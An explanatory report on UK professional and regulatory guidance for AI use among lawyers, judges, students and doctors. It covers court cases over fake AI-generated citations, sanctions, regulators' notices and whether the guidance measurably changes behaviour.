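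The judges also referred Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, to the SRA. He had not known that the cases were fake, and the law centre had not routinely checked barristers' citations. But the council's letters had put him on notice, and his response was inadequate. The judges cleared the paralegal who had sent the emails, because she had passed everything on to her supervisor or the barrister and followed instructions.

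The wasted costs order and the referrals were based on what the lawyers had put before the court and how they behaved afterwards, and nobody proved that AI was involved. A lawyer in the same position therefore gains little by denying that they used a chatbot, and may make things worse.

### The solicitor who relied on his client

In the second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, Hamad Al-Haroun was seeking £89.4 million in damages over a financing agreement. He did his own legal research with public AI tools, search engines and other online sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, repeated the results in a witness statement without checking them. A judicial assistant listed 45 citations in the papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was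 attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

Hussain admitted the failure, apologised and reported himself to the SRA. The High Court accepted that he had not known the citations were false, and observed that a deliberate attempt to deceive Mrs Justice Dias with a fictitious judgment attributed to her was bound to fail. But a lawyer may not rely on a client for the accuracy of citations, and the judges found a "lamentable failure" to make basic checks. They also referred him to the SRA. They did not refer the barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, because he had not put the papers before the court.

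Hussain broke the same duty as Forey, to make sure material is accurate before it goes to a judge. It made no difference that he had never used a chatbot himself. The judges compared AI research to a trainee's work or internet search results, which lawyers must also check before using.

### What a court can do

The High Court set out its powers in some detail so that lawyers would understand the consequences. The table shows the requirements for using each main power and how the courts used it in the two cases.

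| Power | What the court needs | Use in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | A failure by the lawyer, though admonishment alone will rarely be a sufficient response | The judges criticised Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain by name |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs, a fair opportunity for the lawyer to respond, and a just result | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre |
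| Striking out the case | For example, an abuse of the court's process | Not used |
| Referral to a regulator | A likely breach of professional rules | Forey to the BSB; Amadigwe, Hussain and Primus to the SRA |
| Contempt proceedings | Knowledge that the material was false, or no honest belief that it was true; the maximum sentence is two years | Forey met the threshold, but the judges did not proceed |
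| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life imprisonment | Not used |

The court can also make an ordinary costs order. When choosing among these powers, judges consider how the false material reached them, the cost to the other side, the effect on the case and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. This last factor probably explains much of the difference between Forey and Hussain. Hussain's conduct was bad, as his own barrister admitted, but he did not dispute it.

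A lawyer who relies on a chatbot's answer without checking it has been negligent, which is enough for a wasted costs order and a referral but not for contempt or prison. The judges' only example of imprisonment predates chatbots and involved a barrister who received 12 months for deliberately having a fake authority put before a court. Courts can more readily strike out a case, as Mr Justice Fordham did in May 2025 with the appeal of a struck-off solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases and argued that his points were sound anyway.

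### "On its own is insufficient"

The judges quoted the Bar Council, the SRA, the BSB and the guidance for judges, and remarked that there was "no shortage" of professional guidance on the risks. They then turned to the codes of conduct and referred possible breaches of those codes to the regulators. The guidance showed that the danger was well known, but it was not a separate ground for any sanction.

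The judges concluded from the two cases that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". The cases show that some lawyers, despite plenty of warnings, did not make a search that takes minutes and is free, since the National Archives publishes judgments online. Two cases cannot show how many lawyers had read the guidance and followed it.

The judges declared that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives or the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The Bar Council had already given much the same advice, but the duty is now set out in a High Court judgment. The judges also demanded "practical and effective measures" from heads of chambers (the groups in which self-employed barristers share premises and staff),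 managing partners and regulators. In future Hamid hearings, the court will ask whether those leaders have taken such measures.

The court sent its judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and invited them to consider urgently what more they should do. Most of what followed was more guidance. The Law Society added the two cases to its guide to generative AI in September 2025, and the Bar Council revised its own advice in November. The BSB and the SRA issued new documents in May and August 2026 respectively. These responses were slow for a matter the court called urgent, and the SRA's was the slowest, at 14 months.

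### The SRA's warning

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Solicitors Regulation Authority highlights concern over AI-generated inaccuracies and breaches of confidentiality*. Earlier in 2026 the Law Society had asked the SRA to give clear guidance on AI in court documents and to review the Code of Conduct, Solicitor News reported in *Law Society calls for clear rules on AI use in court*. On 17 August the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), but did not change the Code.

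A warning notice has more force than the SRA's earlier risk report. The SRA states that it will take the notice into account when it exercises its regulatory functions, and that solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it are "at risk of disciplinary action". The SRA would still have to prove a breach of its rules, and the notice lists the relevant ones by number.

The SRA's first concern is false material in court and other documents. It expects solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument. The Al-Haroun papers show why checking only that a case exists is not enough. Supervisors may also be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Firms need effective supervision systems, and each firm's compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows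 the rules.

The second concern is confidentiality, on which the SRA relies on a 2026 decision of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges observed that putting a client's letters into an "open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the letters in the public domain. This could also destroy legal professional privilege, the rule that lets clients keep legal advice secret from their opponents.

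The tribunal's description is technically loose, because ChatGPT is not open source and a letter typed into it goes to the company's servers, not onto a public web page. The SRA explains more carefully that the risk depends on the provider's terms, the settings and how the system works, and that a paid tool can also be unsafe. Solicitors should enter client information only where contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. The information must be kept in a secure environment for no longer than necessary, and the provider must not train a model on it without explicit and appropriate authority. A solicitor cannot tell from the chatbot's answers whether these conditions are met, so somebody at the firm has to read the contract.

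### What the BSB and the Bar Council added

The Bar Standards Board's (BSB) guidance took effect on 18 May 2026. The BSB (2026) said it was responding to the growing use of AI, recent cases of misuse and the Ayinde judgment. The guidance explains how the existing Handbook applies to the use of AI. The law firm Spencer West, in *The BSB's new AI guidance* (2026), concluded that there is no "AI exception" to any existing duty.

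The guidance goes beyond restating existing duties in at least two places. The Bar Standards Board expects barristers to maintain a basic level of technological competence, which Spencer West notes applies even to those who never use AI tools. A barrister may receive a solicitor's AI-written research without knowing it, and the reverse almost happened at Haringey Law Centre. The Board also treats the use of an AI tool as outsourcing under rule C86 of the Handbook. That rule calls for a contract that holds the supplier to confidentiality similar to the barrister's own, which gives barristers a specific term to look for before signing up. The standard terms of a free chatbot are unlikely to include it. If a client or a court asks about AI use, the barrister should be open about it.

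According to its front page, the Bar Council's document is not "guidance" in the Handbook's special sense, but its principles reflect "current professional expectations", particularly after the recent High Court judgments. Advice can gain weight in this way without changing its status. Once judges have quoted a warning with approval, a barrister has a weak defence in saying that it was only the Bar Council's opinion.

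### The Law Society on consent and bills

The Law Society gave more detailed guidance on everyday practice in *Using artificial intelligence in legal practice*, a practice note of 21 October 2026. Like the regulators, it stressed that solicitors remain accountable for work that AI produces. It suggested treating the output as sceptically as a trainee's work, according to Rose (2026) in *Law Society*, a report for the news site Legal Futures. Human oversight matters more as systems become more autonomous, as with AI agents that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

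On consent, the advice depends on what the firm does with the client's information:

- Using AI for internal administration may need neither disclosure nor consent.
- Using AI inside the firm's own secure systems, where nobody trains a model on the data, probably needs openness with the client but not formal consent.
- Using client information in a way that could breach confidentiality, including to train AI, probably needs the client's specific consent, which the firm could obtain in its client care letter or terms of engagement.

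If the firm uses AI to advise or inform clients directly, it should make sure they understand where it uses AI in their case. The Law Society also suggests encouraging clients to disclose their own use of AI. If Hussain had asked Al-Haroun where the research came from, he might have been more cautious about it.

Under the advice on fees, a solicitor who charges by the hour may bill only for time actually and properly spent. If a contract review used to take five hours, and a solicitor now spends half an hour running an AI tool and an hour and a half checking and correcting the result, the bill should cover two hours. The solicitor may add a separate technology charge if the client agrees to it in advance. The duty is not new, because charging for the other three hours would be dishonest with or without AI. But clients cannot easily see how long a task took, so it helps them to have a clear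 statement from the profession's own body that they can cite.

The Law Society also responded to the UKJT's point that a professional might be negligent for not using AI, depending partly on what professional bodies recommend. Neither the Law Society nor the SRA has told solicitors when they should use AI, and the Law Society has no plans to do so. For now this helps solicitors who prefer not to use AI, though a court could still decide that a reasonable solicitor would have used it.

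### Enforcement since Ayinde

The Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities during 2025, according to *Digital explainer*, from the legal directory Chambers. In response, it changed a form so that a legal representative who brings a claim must now sign a statement of truth designed to curb the problem. The statement is harder to overlook than a web page of advice because lawyers have to sign it to start the case, and a lawyer who signs a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can be in contempt of court.

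The SRA's notice describes a 2026 Family Court case, *BCP v A Mother*, in which an unregistered barrister who presented herself as a lawyer filed submissions containing material invented by AI. The judge found that she had misled the court unintentionally, and was concerned that she played down how serious this was.

The heaviest sanction so far came in September 2026, when the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off Abhishek Kumar in its first case about AI hallucinations. He was a registered foreign lawyer, meaning he had qualified abroad and the SRA regulated his work in England and Wales. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that the proceedings began over a community order he had received in 2024 for knowingly employing a client who had no right to work in the UK.

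Kumar drafted his defence to the SRA's charges with generative AI. The SRA's barrister found quotations and citations in it that did not match the law. Kumar admitted using AI, but he had drafted that reply with AI too, and it contained more false material. The SRA added a charge. He told the tribunal that he "simply did not have the expertise to verify the AI output" and that the Ayinde judgment did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor. He also said he was not aware of what was going on in the legal world.

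The tribunal rejected this. As a regulated person he had to meet the standards of his profession, and the rules he broke included paragraph 2.4, on properly arguable submissions, because two of the cases he cited did not support his points. It judged his culpability "very high" and would have struck him off for either the conviction or the AI material alone. The finding on the AI material should be read with some care, because the tribunal had already found that he exploited a vulnerable client, and he repeated the mistake in the document that explained it, which few lawyers will do. A solicitor with a clean record who admitted to one false citation should expect a milder sanction.

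Guidance seems to have played almost no part in the decision. Kumar filed his defence before the SRA issued its August notice, and the argument was about the Code and the High Court's judgment. The tribunal did not need proof that he had read any advice on AI, because the rule against unarguable submissions applied to him anyway.

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, referred itself to the SRA in May 2026. According to *What are the risks of using AI for law firms*, also from Chambers, the firm's references included AI hallucinations, and the letter it wrote with AI to explain the error was also wrong. Unlike Haringey Law Centre, a firm of this size could not plead a shortage of money and staff.

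A self-referral is not a finding of misconduct. The SRA's codes oblige firms and solicitors to report serious breaches promptly, including their own. Any sanction would probably rest on competence, the accuracy of what the firm put forward, or supervision. Guidance could matter more here than it did for Kumar. A firm under investigation will want to show that it had assessed the risks, trained its staff and kept up with its regulator's advice, and the SRA will want to know why that did not prevent the second error. Only the earlier warnings can count against Pinsent Masons, because the August notice came three months later.

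### Guidance for judges

Judges have their own guidance, which the senior judiciary revised in April and October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to everyone who holds judicial office under the Lady Chief Justice or the Senior President of Tribunals, and to their clerks, assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. Any use of AI must be consistent with the judiciary's obligation to protect the integrity of the administration of justice.

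The core advice for judges resembles that for lawyers. Judges should not enter private information into a public chatbot, and should check any AI output before relying on it. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the October revision covers bias in training data and hallucinations in more detail. It also explains where to report an accidental disclosure as a data incident. In the Ayinde judgment, the High Court said the April version was just as relevant to lawyers as to judges.

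On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It guides senior judges in their work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, including training, pilots and governance. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's central rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them. Pilots have covered tasks including summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies.

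Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. This protects confidential papers, but it also means the tools cannot look up citations, so judges have to do it themselves. Judges already have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot.

Nobody outside the judiciary can directly enforce these documents. In *Courts* (Sackman, 2025), a written parliamentary answer, a justice minister pointed out that judges are constitutionally independent and have set their own policies on AI. Ministers cannot order a judge to follow those policies. The Information Commissioner can investigate a law firm that leaks client data, but has no power over how courts handle personal data when acting judicially.

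A party who loses because a judge relied on an invented case can appeal on the ground of legal error, and the appeal court would not need to mention the guidance. But an appeal corrects the decision without disciplining the judge, and the party first has to spot the error. An invented case in a published judgment is easy to find, but it would be almost impossible for an outsider to detect that the judge had read and half remembered a misleading AI summary of the evidence.

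Complaints about a judge's personal conduct go to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office, or to the relevant president for most tribunal judges. The office does not review judicial decisions, so it could probably consider a complaint that a judge pasted a family's medical records into a public chatbot, but not a complaint that a judge gave too much weight to an AI summary. A judge who pasted in the records, like a barrister who did the same, could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The Lady Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor decide jointly on any sanction, from formal advice to removal. Removing a judge of the High Court or above requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

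## Do people follow the guidance?

Most breaches of AI guidance are hard to spot, such as a judge relying on a misleading AI summary. Official counts of breaches are small and surveys find that AI use is widespread, but neither shows how often people follow the guidance. The counts include only breaches that someone noticed, and the surveys mostly measure whether people use AI at all, which the guidance usually allows.

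### Penalties in schools and colleges

Schools have the best statistics of the three sectors. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that exam boards in England penalised students in 5,025 malpractice cases in the summer 2025 exams, 2.5% fewer than the year before. Of these, 100 involved plagiarism using AI, up from 85. Boards issued results to 1,376,480 students that summer, so they penalised roughly one student in 14,000 for misusing AI.

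Phones and other devices accounted for 2,225 cases. The mix of offences partly reflects which ones are easy to catch, since an invigilator can see a phone on a desk or hear it ring, but nobody watches a student write a history essay at home.

In 1,125 of the 5,025 cases, students received the heaviest type of penalty, "loss of aggregation or certification opportunity". According to Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), this category also covers disqualification from a single unit or component, and bans on entering future exams, so the figure is not a count of lost qualifications. About a fifth of plagiarism cases, with or without AI, led to this type of penalty, and more than a third ended in a warning.

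These figures, published on 11 December 2025, are still the latest. As of early December 2026, Ofqual's *Statistics* (2024) page, which collects its annual releases, had none for summer 2026.

AI is much more prominent in vocational courses. Ofqual's *Malpractice in vocational and technical qualifications* (2026) covers the 2024 to 2025 academic year. The table compares its two main groups with GCSEs and A levels. Functional Skills are English and maths qualifications that students can take instead of GCSEs.

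| Qualifications in England | Student cases with a penalty | Cases of plagiarism with AI | AI share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, AS and A level, summer 2025 | 5,025 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Vocational qualifications in school performance tables, 2024 to 2025 | 1,195 | 320 | 26.6% |
| Functional Skills, 2024 to 2025 | 1,385 | 50 | 3.7% |

In the middle group, AI was involved in 320 of about 420 plagiarism cases. Plagiarism of all kinds made up 34.3% of that group's student cases in 2024 to 2025, up from 4.8% two years earlier. Many vocational courses rely on written assignments, which give students more opportunities to use a chatbot and assessors more chances to notice. Vocational students are probably no more inclined to cheat than others.

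Camden (2026) reported in *Cheating now worst in functional skills exams* that Ofqual holds no data on the reasons for these trends, and that a rise may reflect better detection. In Functional Skills exams, penalties for breaking the conditions of supervision, such as by leaving an exam early, rose from 20 to 480 in two years. A change in how awarding organisations enforce or record the rule is a more plausible explanation than a 24-fold increase in misconduct.

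### Why so few cases reach the statistics

A chatbot-written essay counts as one of the 100 only if a teacher suspects it, the student has already signed the declaration of authenticity, and the board finds enough evidence and imposes a penalty. A teacher who spots AI text in a draft and makes the student start again has followed the guidance, but the case does not appear in the figures.

Spotting AI misuse in coursework depends first on teachers' instincts. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), a Schools Week article, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, described teachers checking work for uncharacteristic style, unexpected improvement and, increasingly, excessive length. They then have to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to refer. Students can avoid all these signs by asking a chatbot for a shorter, slightly worse essay.

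Bauckham has also asked students directly. Schools Week reported that, at a conference in March 2026, he described students quietly admitting that they use AI for their work and asking him not to tell their teachers. He acknowledged that detection rates were relatively low and warned that AI use was "getting harder and harder to detect". These conversations are anecdotes, and the work the students meant may have been homework. But they had no obvious reason to invent an offence, and may well have understated their AI use because they were talking to the head of the exams regulator.

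Surveys confirm that use is widespread, without showing how much of it breaks the rules:

- Nominet, which runs the register of UK internet names, surveyed young people for the online safety charity Childnet and found that 97% use AI tools, according to the National Education Union's *Surveys show extraordinary scale of young people's use of AI tools*.
- Public First's *Parent Voice Project launches latest report* (2026) found that 57% of parents believed their children used AI for homework. Ten months earlier, 47% had given that answer to the same question.
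- Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) covered almost 4,000 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK and found that they were unclear about appropriate use.

The 97% figure does not measure cheating, because it would include a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe and one who uses it for coursework research and cites it as JCQ requires. The parents' figure is a guess about someone else's behaviour, though its rise is more informative than its level because the question stayed the same. The Oxford University Press finding is the most relevant to the guidance, because it shows that many teenagers still did not know what use of AI was allowed three years after JCQ first issued its rules.

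The official count of penalties is compatible with very different rates of cheating. Suppose 100,000 students a year submit extended essays. If 5% of them let a chatbot write a substantial part without admitting it, there would be 5,000 offences, and boards would have caught one offender in 50 even if all 100 penalties concerned these essays. If only 1% cheated, boards would have caught one in ten.

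The chance of being caught also affects whether the rules deter anyone. Suppose a student expects an undeclared chatbot to add four percentage points to an A level result, and would lose the entire A level if caught. If the chance of detection is one in 50, the expected loss is two points, which is less than the gain. The two are equal when the chance is one in 25. Real students also care about university places and their own honesty. But an exam board cannot impose a penalty much heavier than disqualification, so any further deterrence would have to come from better detection or supervised work.

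Teachers' own compliance is even harder to measure. Exam boards penalised staff in 465 cases in summer 2025, up from 245, but most were for maladministration, meaning mistakes or poor process. Ofqual has no separate category for staff misuse of AI, so a teacher who let a chatbot decide the marks, against JCQ's rules, would not be counted as an AI case. Some staff may not know the rules. One respondent to the National Education Union's *State of education* survey, which opened in early 2026, wanted training and policies on AI "in place in every school for staff and students". Every school must already have a malpractice policy that covers AI, so either this teacher's school had none or the policy had not reached staff. One comment cannot show how common that is.

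### Doctors: plenty of use, no count of breaches

No health body publishes a figure comparable to Ofqual's. NHS England's June 2025 warning about non-compliant scribes did not give a number.

The main evidence on GPs' use of AI comes from surveys. In February 2024, Blease, Locher and colleagues asked 1,006 UK GPs whether they had used AI chatbots to help with any aspect of clinical practice (*Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, 2024). One in five had, most often ChatGPT. Of those who described their use, 29% wrote up appointments with the chatbots and 28% asked them to suggest possible diagnoses. When the team repeated the survey in January 2025, the share had risen to a quarter, and nearly all respondents reported no professional training in the tools. Both samples came from an online network for doctors, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than GPs in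 general.

The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, published a larger survey in December 2025, run with the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of the 2,108 GPs surveyed, 28% used AI at work. Around the start of 2024, the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 929 UK doctors, including hospital doctors, and 29% had used some form of AI in the previous year. That figure includes the use of diagnostic systems that hospitals had bought and approved, so it is not comparable with the GP figures.

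These surveys are old for such a fast-moving subject, and use is almost certainly higher now. All of them predate the supplier registry, and the first two GP surveys predate NHS England's first guidance on scribes.

The headline percentages don't separate approved tools from unapproved ones either. A GP who uses a registered scribe, tells every patient and corrects each draft counts the same as one who pastes a patient's history into a free chatbot. In early 2024 the NHS had no guidance on scribes, but GPs had the same duty of confidentiality as they do today, and a GP who typed in identifiable details could have breached it.

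A survey of compliance would need to ask doctors whether their practice had approved the tool, and how many of their last ten drafts they had read in full before saving. Doctors might not answer the second question honestly, but an auditor could check by comparing a sample of recordings with the final notes. If an AI scribe had invented a symptom and the final note still contained it, the doctor had missed the error or not checked. NHS England already advises practices to audit their notes in roughly this way, but practices don't have to publish the problems they find.

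Errors alone are poor evidence of whether doctors follow the guidance. Healthwatch England found wrong drug names and diagnoses, which could have happened because doctors saved drafts without reading them. But an approved AI scribe can also make mistakes, and a careful doctor can miss a plausible one.

### Lawyers and the false-citation tracker

Lawyers' misuse of AI is easier to count. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a public list of false-citation incidents in UK courts and tribunals. In February 2025 he knew of two or three. By 18 August 2025 there were 12, according to a post for his chambers, Doughty Street. His later article *Fake cases* put the number at 31 or more. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) brought the list to 76 on 3 September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) brought it to 100 eight weeks later.

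The list includes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee cautions that inclusion does not prove that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. The entries are not necessarily separate judgments. The Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

In Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the tracker's entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, including a few lawyers representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers or their teams, and 18% are mixed or unclear. The advice of the Bar Council and the SRA does not apply to a tenant who asks ChatGPT for case law before a hearing. A family lawyer quoted in the Law Gazette described going through a litigant's list of ChatGPT citations that were "all rubbish". The tracker therefore mainly records cases that professional guidance does not cover, and only about 18 of the 100 entries bear on whether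 lawyers follow it.

Eighteen is very few compared with the number of lawyers who use AI. In a 2025 survey by the legal publisher LexisNexis, 61% of UK legal professionals used generative AI for work, up from 46% at the start of that year. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even half that share would mean tens of thousands of users.

The tracker also misses many lawyers who misuse AI. The SRA's 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a single year are more than twice the number of entries Lee attributes to lawyers. Some of the reports may prove unfounded or concern something other than citations, but others will describe mistakes that no judge wrote about. An opponent may spot a false case and get it withdrawn before the hearing. Many cases settle, and much legal work, such as drafting wills and contracts, never comes before a judge. A solicitor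 who types a client's letter into a public chatbot also breaks the guidance, but leaves no false citation for an opponent to find.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. The Bureau counted problems beyond false citations, such as a police officer using Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. Lee's total is higher partly because it goes back further and covers the whole UK.

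The count could rise even if lawyers were not becoming more careless. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and since the Ayinde judgment in June 2025 they have had a High Court decision to rely on when they find a false citation. Readers also send Lee cases, so the tracker includes more of them as it becomes better known. More people are using AI too, which could raise the total even if each user made fewer mistakes. If 10,000 lawyers each had a one in 1,000 chance of filing a false citation in a year, we would expect ten incidents. With 30,000 lawyers and half the risk, we would expect 15.

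The same caution applies to worldwide figures. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists 1,502 cases but does not try to track the "necessarily wider" set of fake citations in court filings.

### How to tell whether guidance changes behaviour

AI tools improved and spread while the UK bodies were writing their guidance, so a comparison over time cannot by itself show the effect of the guidance. If misuse rose after a new document, the document might still have prevented a bigger rise. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure the same behaviour before and after the guidance, in a group that received it and a similar group that did not.

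Comparing coursework marks with exam marks could indicate how common AI misuse is without detecting individual cases. Schools Week reported in March 2026 that Ofqual had been investigating how students' performance in exams relates to their performance in long essays. Students who do well in one usually do well in the other. If coursework marks rose steadily after ChatGPT appeared while the same students' exam marks did not, misuse would be a likely cause, although more generous marking or better teaching of essays could also explain the rise.

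The same measure could test a specific piece of advice. Suppose some schools follow Ofqual's suggestion to supervise coursework more closely and others carry on as before. In both groups, coursework marks start nine points above exam marks. A year later the gap is six points in the schools that changed and ten in those that did not. The best estimate is that closer supervision reduced the gap by four points, because the gap would probably have grown by one without it. Schools that volunteer for extra supervision may differ in other ways, so it would be better to choose the schools at random or introduce the change in stages.

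Official figures will not provide this soon. The summer 2026 release will be the first since Bauckham's March letter to the exam boards, but many students had nearly finished their coursework when he sent it. Any effect of the new authentication sheets will not show before the end of 2027. By then Ofqual may have changed the history and English essays, because it is "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" who wrote unsupervised work, as it told awarding organisations in its November letter. If Ofqual removes or redesigns them, nobody will learn whether the stricter declarations worked.

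People without legal representation can serve as a comparison group for lawyers. They use many of the same chatbots and appear before the same judges, but professional guidance does not bind them. If the lawyers' share of false citations fell after Ayinde while the number from unrepresented people kept rising, that would suggest the warnings had some effect, but the evidence would be weak because lawyers have also been switching to specialist research tools that are less likely to invent cases.

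Researchers could use health surveys in a similar way, by repeating the questions in areas where local NHS bodies fund a safety officer for GP practices and in areas where they do not.

None of the statistics and surveys from the three sectors has both a baseline and a comparison group. The Blease surveys come closest to a baseline, but they measure use of AI rather than compliance with guidance. Measurement is also incomplete for AI that public bodies adopt themselves. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review by the Cambridge academic Holli Sargeant, which found that the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, but not whether it helps people with their legal problems.

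### What research on voluntary codes has found

At least one controlled experiment has tested written guidance in a related profession, software development. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices at work. One group was first shown the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and told to consider it, while a control group was not. The groups' answers did not differ significantly.

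The result is discouraging, but it applies only partly to solicitors and teachers. The code sets broad principles, while the SRA's notice and JCQ's rules set out specific actions, such as checking each citation or handing in a screenshot. The participants also faced no penalty for their answers, unlike a solicitor who cites a fake case in court.

Most voluntary AI codes lack such penalties. Gutierrez and Marchant (2021), in *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 634 non-binding AI programmes from around the world, mostly from 2017 to 2019. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them. The collection predates ChatGPT, and some organisations may have had internal arrangements that they did not publish.

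By that standard, JCQ's rules and the SRA's notice are unusually well supported, while NHS England's advice to GP practices is more like most of the collection.

Organisations can keep promises for reasons other than enforcement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The average was just over 50%, but OpenAI, the highest scorer, reached 83%, so companies that make voluntary commitments can behave very differently. The companies scored lowest, 17% on average, on protecting their models' weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers could score only public information, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, so the low score may reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

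## Do the different bodies say the same thing?

The UK bodies that issue this guidance mostly agree that a person must check what an AI tool produces and that a person is responsible for its mistakes. They differ on what counts as AI, whether users must disclose that they used it, and what data they may enter.

The table compares the current texts of five documents. Three are the exam boards' rules from JCQ, NHS England's guidance on AI scribes and the SRA's warning notice to solicitors. The barristers' row comes from the Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026). The last document, *The JAC’s artificial intelligence (AI) guidance*, is for people applying to the Judicial Appointments Commission to become judges in England and Wales.

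| Issuer and users | What counts as AI | Must users disclose it? | Who checks the output? | What data may go in? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCQ, for students | Tools that supply information or content for assessed work, with examples by name | Yes, with the tool's name, the date and a copy of the exchange | The student verifies the content; the teacher checks that the work is the student's own | No general rule for students | The student for misuse; the teacher for the mark |
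| NHS England, for clinicians | AI products that turn speech into notes and letters | To the patient, yes; in the note, it is only good practice | The clinician, every time | Patient data, in a product the organisation has approved | The clinician for the record; the organisation may be liable |
| SRA, for solicitors | Technology with some autonomy, whose outputs nobody programmed in advance | No rule in the notice | The solicitor and any supervisor | Client data, if contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it | The solicitor and the firm |
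| BSB, for barristers | Mainly generative AI, but the principles cover any technology | If a client, the court or the BSB asks, if AI materially affects the service, or if the law requires it | The barrister | Client data, if the tool and its contract keep it confidential | The barrister personally |
| JAC, for candidates | No definition | No rule | The candidate | No selection material; no rule on the candidate's own draft | The candidate |

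The definitions matter most for everyday software. A spellchecker that looks words up in a list is not AI under the SRA's definition, but a grammar tool that suggests new sentences probably is. BCS, the professional body for IT, which also awards qualifications, has a wider definition. Its *Using Artificial Intelligence in Assessments* (2026) lists grammar checkers, translation software and office note-takers as AI applications, and requires learners to reference any use of AI in their work.

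### One example: AI rewrites a draft

Suppose someone writes a rough draft, asks an AI tool to rewrite it more clearly, and submits the result without mentioning the tool.

A student who has AI rewrite their A level coursework draft without acknowledging it commits malpractice, because JCQ requires students to write in their own words and to acknowledge AI. Rewriting was part of Candidate B's offence in the AQA history case, though a student who did nothing else might receive a lighter penalty. Acknowledged rewriting would not be malpractice, but the teacher could not give credit for any skill the tool had supplied. But on a BCS project, learners may use AI to refine their own work, so the only offence would be failing to acknowledge it.

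A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note probably breaks no rule if they check the final version. NHS England considers it good practice to add a line saying that an ambient scribe helped to write a letter or summary, but does not require it. The patient must know about the scribe if it recorded the consultation. The guidance covers products that start from speech, so it is less clear about a doctor who types a note after the patient has left and asks an approved tool to tidy it, though the duty to keep accurate records still applies.

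A lawyer can normally use AI to rewrite a skeleton argument, the written outline of a case given to the judge before a hearing, without saying so. Under the judges' guidance, as the Bar Standards Board (BSB) quotes it, there is "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to its use" if the lawyer uses AI responsibly, although this depends on context. If the judge asks, a barrister must answer openly. The barrister must also check the new version against the law, because a chatbot asked to make an argument more forceful could easily change "may" to "requires", the mistake in Sarah Forey's grounds. The BSB classes minor text edits as likely to be low risk, but drafting and court submissions as likely to be high risk, so rewriting a whole skeleton calls for more care than correcting its punctuation.

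The Judicial Appointments Commission lets people applying to become judges use AI to improve the grammar, clarity and structure of examples they wrote themselves, and has no rule that they must disclose it. The AI must not add substance or overstate the candidate's experience. If it changes "I assisted at an inquest" to "I led an inquest", the candidate has broken the rules, and the commission could disqualify them from this and future selection exercises and report them to their professional regulator. Candidates must not use AI at all in the qualifying tests, even to refine an answer.

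### Differences with a reason, and differences without one

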